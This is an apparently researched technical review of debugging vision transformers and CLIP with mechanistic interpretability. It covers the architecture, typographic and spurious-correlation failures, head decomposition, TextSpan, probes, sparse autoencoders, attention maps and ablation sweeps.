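# Debugging Vision Transformers with Mechanistic Interpretability

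## How a vision transformer works and what it means to debug one

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which internal parts of a trained network carry out which steps of a computation. Debugging a ViT this way starts from a fault, such as a model that labels an apple as an iPod because someone has stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Researchers look for the part of the network that produces the error, test whether that part causes it, and then alter it while leaving the rest alone.

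The usual alternative is to retrain the model on better data, which may remove the symptom but leaves the cause unknown. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) cites the opacity of vision models as its motivation, noting that they are vulnerable to simple attacks, rely on shortcuts, and are difficult to debug in safety-critical settings.

### One image through the network

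*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, introduced the vision transformer in three sizes. The smallest, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. ViT-B/16 is ViT-Base with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

ViT-B/16 takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into square patches. With height $H$, width $W$ and patch side $P$, the number of patches is $N = HW/P^2 = 224 \times 224 / 16^2 = 196$, in a 14 × 14 grid. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The two sizes match by coincidence; ViT-Large maps the same patch to 1,024 numbers. The network then adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which encodes the patch's place in the grid. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, making 197 vectors, or tokens,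 in total. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and starts with the same value for every image, but information from the patches is added to it as it passes through the network. The final classifier uses only this token.

Twelve layers then update the tokens, each in two steps. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all the tokens as they enter layer $\ell$, then

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

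$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale. MSA is multi-head self-attention, and MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network. The plus signs, which matter a great deal for debugging, mean that each block adds what it computes from the tokens back to them rather than replacing them. Every token is therefore a running sum of its starting value and everything the blocks have added since, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream.

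The attention step moves information between tokens. Each of the 12 heads in a layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each a vector of 64 numbers. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, divides each result by $\sqrt{64}$, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Loosely, the query describes the kind of content a token should receive, the key describes the kind it can provide, and the value is the content that the head copies. A head can therefore go wrong by putting its weight on the wrong patch, or by copying the wrong content from the right one.

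The MLP block processes each token separately, through a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons, while attention can move information between any two patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image and others mainly to nearby patches, and that the typical attention distance grew with depth. ViT-B/16 has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and 36,864 MLP neurons, and a fault may lie in any of them.

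### CLIP and zero-shot classification

An ordinary classifier can only choose among the categories in its training set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that has no fixed list of categories. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder (a ViT in several versions) and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs did not. To classify a new photograph, the user writes a caption for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called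 zero-shot classification because the model receives no labelled examples of the task. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of everyday categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. Many debugging studies use CLIP, partly because the shared space lets researchers compare what a component adds to the image vector with the vectors of words, and so describe the component in plain language.

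### Four failures that recur

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels that people cannot see, made by an attacker to change the model's answer. In 2017, MIT students altered a photograph of four machine guns so that Google's Cloud Vision service classified it as probably a helicopter, and they did so without access to the system's code (Fortune, 2017). That was before the ViT, but the attack does not depend on the architecture. *Pixels still beat text*, a researcher's post, describes attacking CLIP with pixel perturbations too.

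A model can fail without an attacker when it relies on a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the label in the training data without defining it. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. A model can do well on average by classifying the background, but it will then misclassify a land bird over a lake. Average accuracy hides this problem, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

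In a typographic attack, a misleading word placed in the scene causes the model to label the image by the word instead of the object. The apple with the handwritten "iPod" note comes from an OpenAI demonstration, which The Decoder described along with a dog misclassified as a pizza in the same way. OpenAI noted that the attack requires only pen and paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme case, in which the model gave iPod 95.5% and meerkat 0.2% after the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat. OpenAI traced the weakness in a ResNet version of CLIP, but ViT versions share it.

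Reading text in an image can also help the model classify it correctly. *Pixels still beat text* reports that CLIP correctly classified 87.37% of the images in a small ten-category benchmark, and all of them once the author had pasted a handwritten label with the correct class name on each. A repair that stops the model from using text also removes this benefit.

Artifact tokens are a fault inside the network that often leaves the final label intact. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that in large ViTs, about 2% of patch tokens end up with a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These outliers sit on uninformative patches, such as plain background. A simple classifier that predicted a token's position in the image from the token itself was correct 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for outliers. But a classifier that identified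 the aircraft model in a photograph from a single patch token was correct 79.1% of the time with outliers and 17.1% with normal tokens. The paper concludes that the network discards the local content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues trained the model with a few spare tokens, which they called registers. The outliers then disappeared from the patches, and results improved on tasks that need local detail. For DINOv2, a ViT that Meta trained without labels, the score on one object-finding benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4, while ImageNet accuracy hardly moved (84.3% to 84.8%). A CLIP-type model did slightly worse on the same object-finding test with registers. Newer designs have still adopted them. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default and combines them with a different scheme for encoding position.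 How often outliers occur depends partly on how one defines them. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff by eye, at a norm of 150, where the distribution for DINOv2 splits in two. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% of norms in each model, which marks some tokens as outliers even in a healthy network.

### From a fault to a repair

Debugging then has four steps: locate a suspect component, verify that it causes the failure, repair it, and retest the repaired model on new data and against attackers who know about the repair. Locating a suspect can start with observation, such as seeing that, through a certain head, the class token draws heavily on the patches with the note. But that head's activity may accompany the error without causing it, so verification requires an intervention.

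Ablation is the simplest method. The researcher overwrites a component's output with zeros or with its average over many images (the choice affects the result) and checks whether the failure goes away. Its drawback is that it removes everything the component does. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting activations in one run of a model with those saved from a run on a different input. If the two inputs are nearly identical, the swap isolates whatever differs between them. The terms overlap in practice, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, counts ablation as a form of patching.

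In the apple example, a researcher can test one head using a photograph with the note and a clean one without it. The researcher runs the model on the clean photograph, saves the head's output, and inserts it into a run on the photograph with the note. If the answer returns to "apple", the head's clean output was sufficient to restore the correct answer. Patching the head's output from the photograph with the note into the clean run tests whether its clean output is necessary to keep the answer correct. Good pairs are harder to make for images than for sentences, where one can swap a single word. To make such pairs, Żukowska and colleagues cut the object, say a zebra, out of a photograph and use an image-generation model to fill the hole with plausible background.

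Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoring a component's clean activation can leave the output unchanged even when the component matters. Suppose the model needs clean input from two heads at once to answer "apple". Restoring either head alone then changes nothing, and only the reverse test, corrupting one head at a time in a clean run, reveals that both matter. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere, which does not follow.

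A further complication is that a component can act on the answer by more than one route. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the additions in the residual stream to write CLIP's image vector as a sum. Leaving layer normalisation aside,

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{cls}$$

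where $I$ is the image, $Z^0$ the tokens at the start, $\hat{Z}^l$ the tokens after the attention step of layer $l$, $P$ the final projection into the space shared with text, and the subscript *cls* picks out the class token. Each term is the direct effect of one block, what the block itself adds to the output. The attention terms split further into one term per head and per patch. An indirect effect is the influence that a component has because later components take its output as their input, and the sum does not display it.

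A component's direct effect on the output can differ greatly from its total effect. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effects of all the MLP blocks in a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP with their averages, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 70.22% to 67.04%. This doesn't show that the MLP blocks are dispensable, because the experiment left everything they pass on to later attention heads in place. Conversely, a late head with a large direct effect on the wrong answer may only be relaying an error from several layers earlier. Path patching addresses this by letting a swapped activation reach only one chosen later component.

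Once the cause is reasonably certain, the repair may be as small as switching off a few attention heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) makes a finer repair by editing the activations of the neurons that create artifact tokens.

Retesting can show that a repair is narrower than it looked. The new data should differ from the images that guided the repair, and should include ordinary images to reveal any damage to normal performance. *SCAM* (2025) is one such dataset for typographic attacks. Nine people photographed objects with handwritten notes, using their own phones and handwriting, and each scene also comes in a clean version and one with a digitally inserted word.

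A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. *Dyslexify* acknowledges that such tests are standard for adversarial defences but reports none, arguing that typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use gradients from the model's answer to find a better word. This argument is only partly convincing, because an attacker can also try many words, sizes and positions and keep what works. The MIT students fooled Cloud Vision without seeing its code.

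### Why a heatmap is not enough

Developers have also long used heatmaps, which colour the pixels that mattered most to an image model's answer. For the apple, a heatmap would probably highlight the note, and a developer would learn that the text caused the error. That is useful, but it doesn't show which of the 144 heads to change. Gandelsman and colleagues add that heatmaps do not show the effect of properties without a specific location, such as an object's size or shape.

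Heatmaps made from attention weights can also mislead. Darcet and colleagues found that the attention maps of several widely used ViTs had isolated peaks at artifact tokens, often on empty background. Someone who took these peaks as evidence that the model relies on the background would look for a spurious correlation that may not exist.

### Kinds of study

Research on faults in ViTs can be grouped by how close it comes to repairing them. Observational studies record what heads and layers compute over many images and describe it in words or as a list of features found with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary). These studies identify components that might cause a fault. Removal studies ablate components and count the errors that appear or disappear. Where matched pairs of images exist, researchers can compare two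 runs and swap activations between them to trace a circuit, a small set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces that behaviour when it works alone. Repair trials alter the suspected component and measure accuracy before and after, and they provide the most direct evidence that debugging is useful in practice. A smaller body of work tests whether the methods themselves pick out the right component and whether they would pick out the same one again.

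## Reading what heads and layers encode

A researcher can locate a fault by observation by looking for a component whose content matches the error. For example, if a model mistakes an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, the researcher might look for a head that responds to lettering. For CLIP, the most direct way to do this starts with Gandelsman and colleagues' expression of the image vector as a sum over layers, because that sum can be split further into contributions from individual heads and patches.

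### Splitting the image vector into heads and patches

The split works because attention is a weighted sum. Once a head has computed its attention weights, it only multiplies each token by a fixed matrix and adds up the weighted results. For the class token in layer $l$, leaving layer normalisation aside,

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

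Here $H$ is the number of heads, $N$ the number of patches, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ the weight that head $h$ puts on token $i$ when it updates the class token (token 0 is the class token itself). The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines two steps, computing the value and writing it back into the residual stream. Multiplying each term by the projection $P$ gives

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

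which is what patch $i$ adds to the image vector through head $h$ of layer $l$. Summing over patches gives the contribution of a whole head, $c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$. Summing over layers and heads instead gives the contribution of one patch.

Layer normalisation, which the real network applies before the projection, does not fit this scheme because it divides the class token by its own standard deviation, which depends on all the terms at once. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation during the run and treat them as constants, so the sum is exact for that image. The sum only approximately predicts the effect of changing a component, since the change would also alter the standard deviation.

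CLIP scores a caption $t$ by the dot product of its vector, $M_{\text{text}}(t)$, with the image vector, scaled by the lengths of both vectors. The dot product distributes over sums, so each head's contribution to the score is a single number, $\langle M_{\text{text}}(t), c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}\rangle$. A researcher can therefore list how much each head added to the score of any wrong answer.

Before reading individual heads, Gandelsman and colleagues checked which terms matter. In ViT-L, a larger encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads, averaging out the direct effects of all the MLP blocks lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%, a smaller drop than in ViT-B/16. Also averaging out what the class token copies from itself still left accuracy at 73.87%. When they averaged out the attention layers from the bottom up, accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four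 layers, where it fell sharply. This leaves the 64 heads in those four layers to read, out of 384.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must choose between "waterbird" and "landbird" for a photograph of a land bird over a lake. (The numbers here are invented.) Let a head's score be what it adds to the "waterbird" caption minus what it adds to the "landbird" caption, so that a positive total means "waterbird". A location head contributes +0.8 because of the lake, a shape head −0.5 and a colour head −0.1. The total is

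$$0.8 - 0.5 - 0.1 = +0.2$$

and the model gives the wrong answer, although two of the three heads favoured the right one. Now replace the location head's output with its average over many images, which is worth +0.1:

$$0.1 - 0.5 - 0.1 = -0.5$$

The answer is now "landbird". The same replacement can break a correct answer when the background is the only good evidence the model has. If a water bird with an unusual outline gets +0.8 from the location head, −0.2 from the shape head and nothing from the colour head, its total falls from +0.6 to −0.1.

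Gandelsman and colleagues used this kind of replacement to raise CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but they first had to find out which heads encode location.

### Labelling heads with TextSpan

Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes a head by choosing sentences from a fixed pool. The pool held 3,498 general image descriptions, which the researchers obtained by prompting ChatGPT. For one head, the algorithm works as follows:

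1. Run the model on many images and save the head's contribution to the image vector for each one.
2. Encode every sentence in the pool with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each sentence vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every saved output, and select the sentence whose values vary most from image to image.
4. Subtract from all the outputs, and from all the sentence vectors, whatever lies along the direction of the selected sentence.
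5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has the desired length.

Step 3 uses the variance because a sentence that matches every image equally well doesn't help describe what the head distinguishes. Step 4 prevents the list from filling with near-synonyms. The procedure resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that every direction must correspond to a sentence.

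Some of the resulting lists have a clear theme. For head 11 of layer 21 (counting layers from zero), the top five descriptions name the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. For head 8 of layer 22, all five describe photos with a particular letter, and for head 11 of the same layer they concern colour, starting with charcoal grey and sepia. When a typographic attack fools the model, the letter head is an obvious candidate for the cause, and the location heads are candidates when a model classifies birds by their background. Other lists have no apparent theme, such as the one for head 2 of layer 20, where the top five are a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm.

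To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's output with its projection onto the 60 sentences chosen for it, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Sentences from the ChatGPT pool did better than common English words or random directions at every list length they tried. The test shows that 60 sentences together preserve most of what a head contributes to classification, but a one-word label such as "location", which a person bases on the first few sentences, may not cover everything the head does.

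In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) measured how well such labels fit. They used ChatGPT to generate a label from each head's top five descriptions, then used three language models to check whether each description matched the label. A head's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of descriptions that all three classified as matching. One head labelled "locations" scored 3 because two of its descriptions were about animals. The language models' classifications agreed well with a human check of 100 head descriptions from each of three models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8), though the human was one of the paper's authors.

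They also tested whether heads with consistent labels matter more. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the heads that scored 5 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 categories, from 68.22% to 51.70%. Switching off those that scored 0 or 1 reduced it only to 65.38%, and switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the top-scoring group also reduced it much less than switching off the top scorers. The pattern reversed in a ViT-B/16 trained on a different dataset, where accuracy on the ten-category CIFAR-10 fell from 82.82% to 75.38% without the low-scoring heads, but only to 78.91% without the high-scoring ones. Someone who inspects only the heads with clear labels may therefore miss the one that causes the fault.

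The labels also depend on the pool. TextSpan always returns the best sentence in the pool, even if none describes what the head responds to. Gandelsman and colleagues enlarged their pool by asking ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, which made those patterns easier to find again. They offer three explanations for heads without a clear role: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or the head may have a role only in combination with other heads. The lists of sentences alone aren't enough to determine which explanation applies.

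### Models without a text encoder

TextSpan needs a space shared with text, which most ViTs lack. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to five other models, including DeiT, which learned from ImageNet's labels, and DINOv2. Their software first splits a model's final vector into the direct contributions $c_i$ of its components, by tracing the computation backwards from the output until it reaches a step that is not linear. It then learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to the vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ that CLIP computes for the same image. Training minimises

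$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{T} f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The first term measures how much the total differs in direction from CLIP's vector. The second keeps each map close to a pure rotation, so that a component that mostly encodes shape before the mapping still does afterward. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

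DeiT's classifier has its own vector for each ImageNet category, and TextSpan can use these vectors instead of CLIP to check the result. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten category names found through CLIP exactly matched those found with DeiT's own vectors. A single map shared by all components did worse, at 8%. Exact matching counts near-synonyms as misses, but 18.5% is still low enough that a label for a single component of such a model needs a separate check.

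Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that roles are less concentrated outside CLIP. Many components of the ImageNet-trained models encoded the same feature, and in the larger models individual components responded only weakly to any feature but together encoded it well. They therefore give every component a score for every feature instead of one label. When they averaged out layers from the top down, the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 soon dropped to zero, while models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. The ability to find a location head and switch it off is thus partly peculiar to CLIP, and in other models a repair may have to cover many components.

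### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's saved activations while the network stays fixed. To test whether layer 6 encodes the background, a researcher could save the class token $z$ at that layer for a few thousand photographs, label each one as land or water, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot z + b$ is positive for water. If the probe is accurate on new photographs, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information first appears. The study of artifact tokens used linear probes to predict a token's position, and *Dyslexify* uses probes to look for written words inside CLIP.

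Unlike TextSpan, a probe does not need a text encoder, and it can detect information that no single head carries. But the researcher must already suspect that the model encodes a property, and must have images labelled for it. A more serious weakness is that the network may not use the information the probe decodes. A ViT that classifies birds perfectly by their shape may still carry the background in its class token, and a probe for the background would be just as accurate as in a model that relies on it. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to remove or change the background information and check whether the classification changes.

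### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are not always the right units to label. A single neuron in CLIP often responds to several unrelated things, for example ships and cars, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so that features must share them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these features again. In the TopK version, it encodes an activation vector $x$ as $z$ and reconstructs it as $\hat{x}$:

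$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The vector $z$ has one number per entry of the learned dictionary, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. Training adjusts the matrices and the vector $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. An older version adds a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$, to the error instead of fixing $k$. In both versions, allowing fewer active features makes each vector easier to inspect but the reconstruction less accurate.

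The features come without names, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the images and patches that activate it most and describing what they share. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this by hand for 6,600 features from all layers of three ViTs. Raters who did not know whether they were seeing an SAE feature or an ordinary neuron judged the features easier to interpret in every layer, and 16 participants from outside the field agreed. Early features responded to colours, lines or corners, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. One feature in the sixth layer responded to the foreheads of various animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to name, because some seemed to represent things like the gap between two objects.

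Such labels can point to a fault. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the features that contributed most to the answer "freight car" included one for graffiti, which suggests that the model may classify a wall with graffiti as a freight car. But automatic labeling methods often use CLIP to match features to a list of concepts, so, like TextSpan, they depend on what the list contains. And labels based on the images that activate a feature most strongly, whether written by a person or a program, may not describe the many images that activate it only weakly.

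Training SAEs takes considerable computing time, so publicly released ones are useful. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source toolkit for accessing the internal activations of more than 75 image and video transformers, along with over 80 trained SAEs and related models for CLIP and DINO. Most of the SAEs expand vectors of 768 numbers into dictionaries of 49,152 features. The toolkit also includes ablation tools and small ViTs of one to four layers for testing ideas with little computing.

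The SAEs were much less sparse than those for language models. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has between 12 and 74 active features per token, while a CLIP model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels has over 500 per patch at a similar quality of reconstruction. With about 50 patches, a single image has some 25,000 active features at each layer, far too many to inspect by hand. Limiting each patch to 64 or 128 active features still left features that mixed several meanings. Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may be denser than text, or that training methods developed for language may not suit vision.

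Their measurements also show how much an SAE can miss. They replaced activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the resulting increase in classification loss with the increase from deleting the activations. For most layers, the reconstruction avoided over 99% of the increase caused by deletion. But for the class token in the last layer, one SAE captured only 65% of the variance and avoided 84% of the increase. Another SAE for the same place slightly reduced the loss, perhaps because it removed noise. In both cases the model with the SAE differs from the original, and a fault may lie in what the SAE leaves out.

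### Do attention maps explain decisions?

An attention map, the simplest of these tools, shows the weights $\alpha_i$ that one head assigns to the patches as a grid over the image. The method also works for ViTs that classify spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. If the class token attends mostly to the patches with the handwritten note, the note may have caused the answer, but the map alone does not establish this.

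Researchers, mainly those who study language models, have disputed whether this inference is sound since 2019. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes how Jain and Wallace constructed attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones, often favouring entirely different words, while the model's predictions hardly changed. They also found that the original weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar result from Serrano and Smith. They found that removing the words with the most attention often had little effect, while removing words with little attention sometimes caused the model to fail.

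Defenders of attention maps can reply that the weights are part of the computation, and that the model may have used them even if a different set gives the same result. According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter separated two standards that the debate had mixed up. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Attention maps are often plausible, but only an intervention can show whether a particular map is also faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that the maps are useful for generating hypotheses but insufficient for confirming them.

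The decomposition of CLIP helps explain why attention maps mislead. A patch's contribution is $P\,\alpha_i W_{VO} z_i$, but the map shows only $\alpha_i$. A patch with a large weight adds little to the answer if the content copied from it is mostly unrelated to the candidate captions, and the map is the same for every caption. When Gandelsman and colleagues used the full contributions to separate objects from their backgrounds, they classified 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 65.67% using raw attention weights. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the patches, reached 60.63%.

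However, these percentages measure plausibility, since they are higher when a map matches the outline a person would draw around the object. If a model classifies birds by the water behind them, a faithful map should highlight the water. That map would score badly on this test, even though it is the kind needed for debugging.

### What direct effects leave out

The decomposition and TextSpan describe only direct effects, so they miss what the MLP blocks contribute through later attention heads. In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured a neuron's second-order effect, which reaches the output through exactly one later attention layer. Suppose a neuron writes in the fixed direction $w$, with activation $p_i$ at token $i$. Its second-order effect on the image vector is then

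$$\sum_{\text{later heads}}\;\sum_i P\,\alpha_i\, W_{VO}\,(p_i\, w)$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $W_{VO}$ belong to each later head in turn. This is the formula for a patch's contribution, with the whole token $z_i$ replaced by the neuron's own share of it, and added up over every head in the layers after the neuron's.

The paper compared this with the more familiar approach of replacing the neurons' activations with their averages and letting the rest of the model run as usual. In layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model, replacing all the activations left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while averaging out only the same neurons' second-order effects reduced it to 29.6%. The paper attributes the difference to self-repair, in which later components partly compensate when an earlier one stops working, making it look less important than it is. Each neuron's second-order effect was large for fewer than 2% of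 images, so a neuron that causes a rare error may look inactive when its effect is averaged over a dataset.

The second-order effect is only part of a neuron's total effect. It holds later attention weights fixed, although the neuron can also change where later heads attend, and it omits paths through other MLP blocks or through several attention layers in sequence.

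## Removing heads one at a time

Labels and attention maps can suggest which head causes a fault. A researcher can test this by removing the head and measuring what changes. If no particular head is suspected, the researcher can run an ablation sweep, which repeats this test for every head, one at a time.

### The procedure and its origins

1. Choose a set of images and a measure of error, and record the intact model's error $\mathcal{L}$.
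2. Overwrite the output of one head, head $h$ of layer $l$, on every image. Leave the rest of the network alone.
3. Measure the error again, as $\mathcal{L}^{(l,h)}$, and record the change, for instance as a percentage: $100 \times (\mathcal{L}^{(l,h)} - \mathcal{L})/\mathcal{L}$.
4. Restore the head and move on to the next.

For ViT-Base this takes 144 runs. The images chosen in step 1 determine what the sweep measures. On ordinary images, it ranks heads by how much normal performance depends on them. To find the cause of a typographic error, the researcher would have to run the sweep on images of apples with an "iPod" note and count how many answers change back to "apple". Most of the sweeps described below use ordinary images.

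The method comes from research on language models. Kadem and Zheng credit it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed little. In the same year, Voita and colleagues trained an on/off switch for every head, with a penalty on the number left on. They could also remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. Research on removing layers gave similar results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) cites earlier work in which residual networks behaved like collections of shallower networks, so removing one block did little harm.

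Much of the early work on heads aimed to make models faster, as Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*. Dispensable heads are useful for that purpose, but they make debugging harder because a sweep in which removing most heads makes no difference provides few leads.

### The spectrogram study

Of the studies that apply the sweep to a ViT, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) is the most directly aimed at debugging. The images were 100,000 synthetic spectrograms (plots of sound frequency against time), each containing a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises or falls. Bahador deliberately left in titles, axis labels and colour bars, which a model should not need. The model was a pretrained ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to predict the chirp's start time, start frequency and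 end frequency. A small network computed these values from the class token.

Bahador zeroed the query, key and value weights of one head at a time and measured the mean squared error of the predictions. Removing a head from layers 1 to 3 increased the error by 0.11% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09%. In layer 6, the average increase was 0.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.02%.

Bahador also inspected the attention maps. Some heads in layer 4 and layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp, for example head 4 of layer 6. Head 12 of layer 12 attended to many unrelated regions. Several early heads each attended to one kind of distractor. Head 1 of layer 1 attended to text, head 5 of the same layer to colour bars, and several heads in layers 2 and 3 to the edges and corners of the plot. Bahador concludes that the early layers contribute little to the task, and suggests that developers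 could remove some heads from these layers to save computing time.

The effects in layer 6 and the early layers differ threefold, but both are very small. A 0.34% increase in squared error is about a 0.17% increase in the typical error, so a model that was usually wrong by 100 milliseconds would now be wrong by about 100.17 milliseconds. No single head in these layers appears necessary for locating the chirp.

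The labels for the heads are also less reliable than they appear. Bahador assigned them by inspecting attention maps that exclude the class token, which the model uses to make its prediction. The maps show only which patches the other patches attend to, averaged over the image. A head whose patches attend only to the chirp may pass little of that information to the class token. Similarly, a layer 1 head that attends to text may have no influence on the prediction, or later heads may pass the text information on.

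The paper's abstract says that the work identified vulnerabilities and advanced safer AI. However, the paper reports no fix, and no test that changes the distractors while keeping the chirp the same. Such a test would be fairly simple with synthetic images. One could change the title or move the colour bar, check whether the predicted start time changes, and then repeat the check with the text-reading head switched off. Without this test, the study shows that some heads attend to distractors, but not that the distractors cause errors.

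### Why a small effect is ambiguous

Bahador suggests that the effects in the early layers may be small because the heads are unimportant or because other heads compensate for their loss. Removing heads one at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a decision requires a signal of at least 4, and two heads each supply 5. Removing either head leaves 5, which is enough, so the sweep gives both heads an effect of zero, but removing both makes the decision fail. Two heads that supplied nothing would get the same scores in the sweep. Several early heads may therefore be needed as a group even if each one is dispensable on its own.

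Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models, though its extent varies. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied language models that take images as input, in cases where the image contradicts what the model has learned about the world. Removing a group of 21 heads that favoured the learned answer changed Qwen-VL 7B's answer on many examples. On 85.5% of those examples, no single head's removal changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

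Sweeps should record the model's scores as well as its final answers, because the scores recover some of the lost information. In the same experiments, removing a single head lowered the learned answer's lead over the alternative by 0.2 to 1.7 points, even when the answer stayed the same. In the example above, a researcher who recorded the signal would see it fall from 10 to 5.

Measuring scores may not be enough to detect the effect of removing a single head. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured scores and found no significant change for most examples when it removed heads individually. Its main method removes 75% of the heads at a time, so that fewer backups remain to mask a head's contribution.

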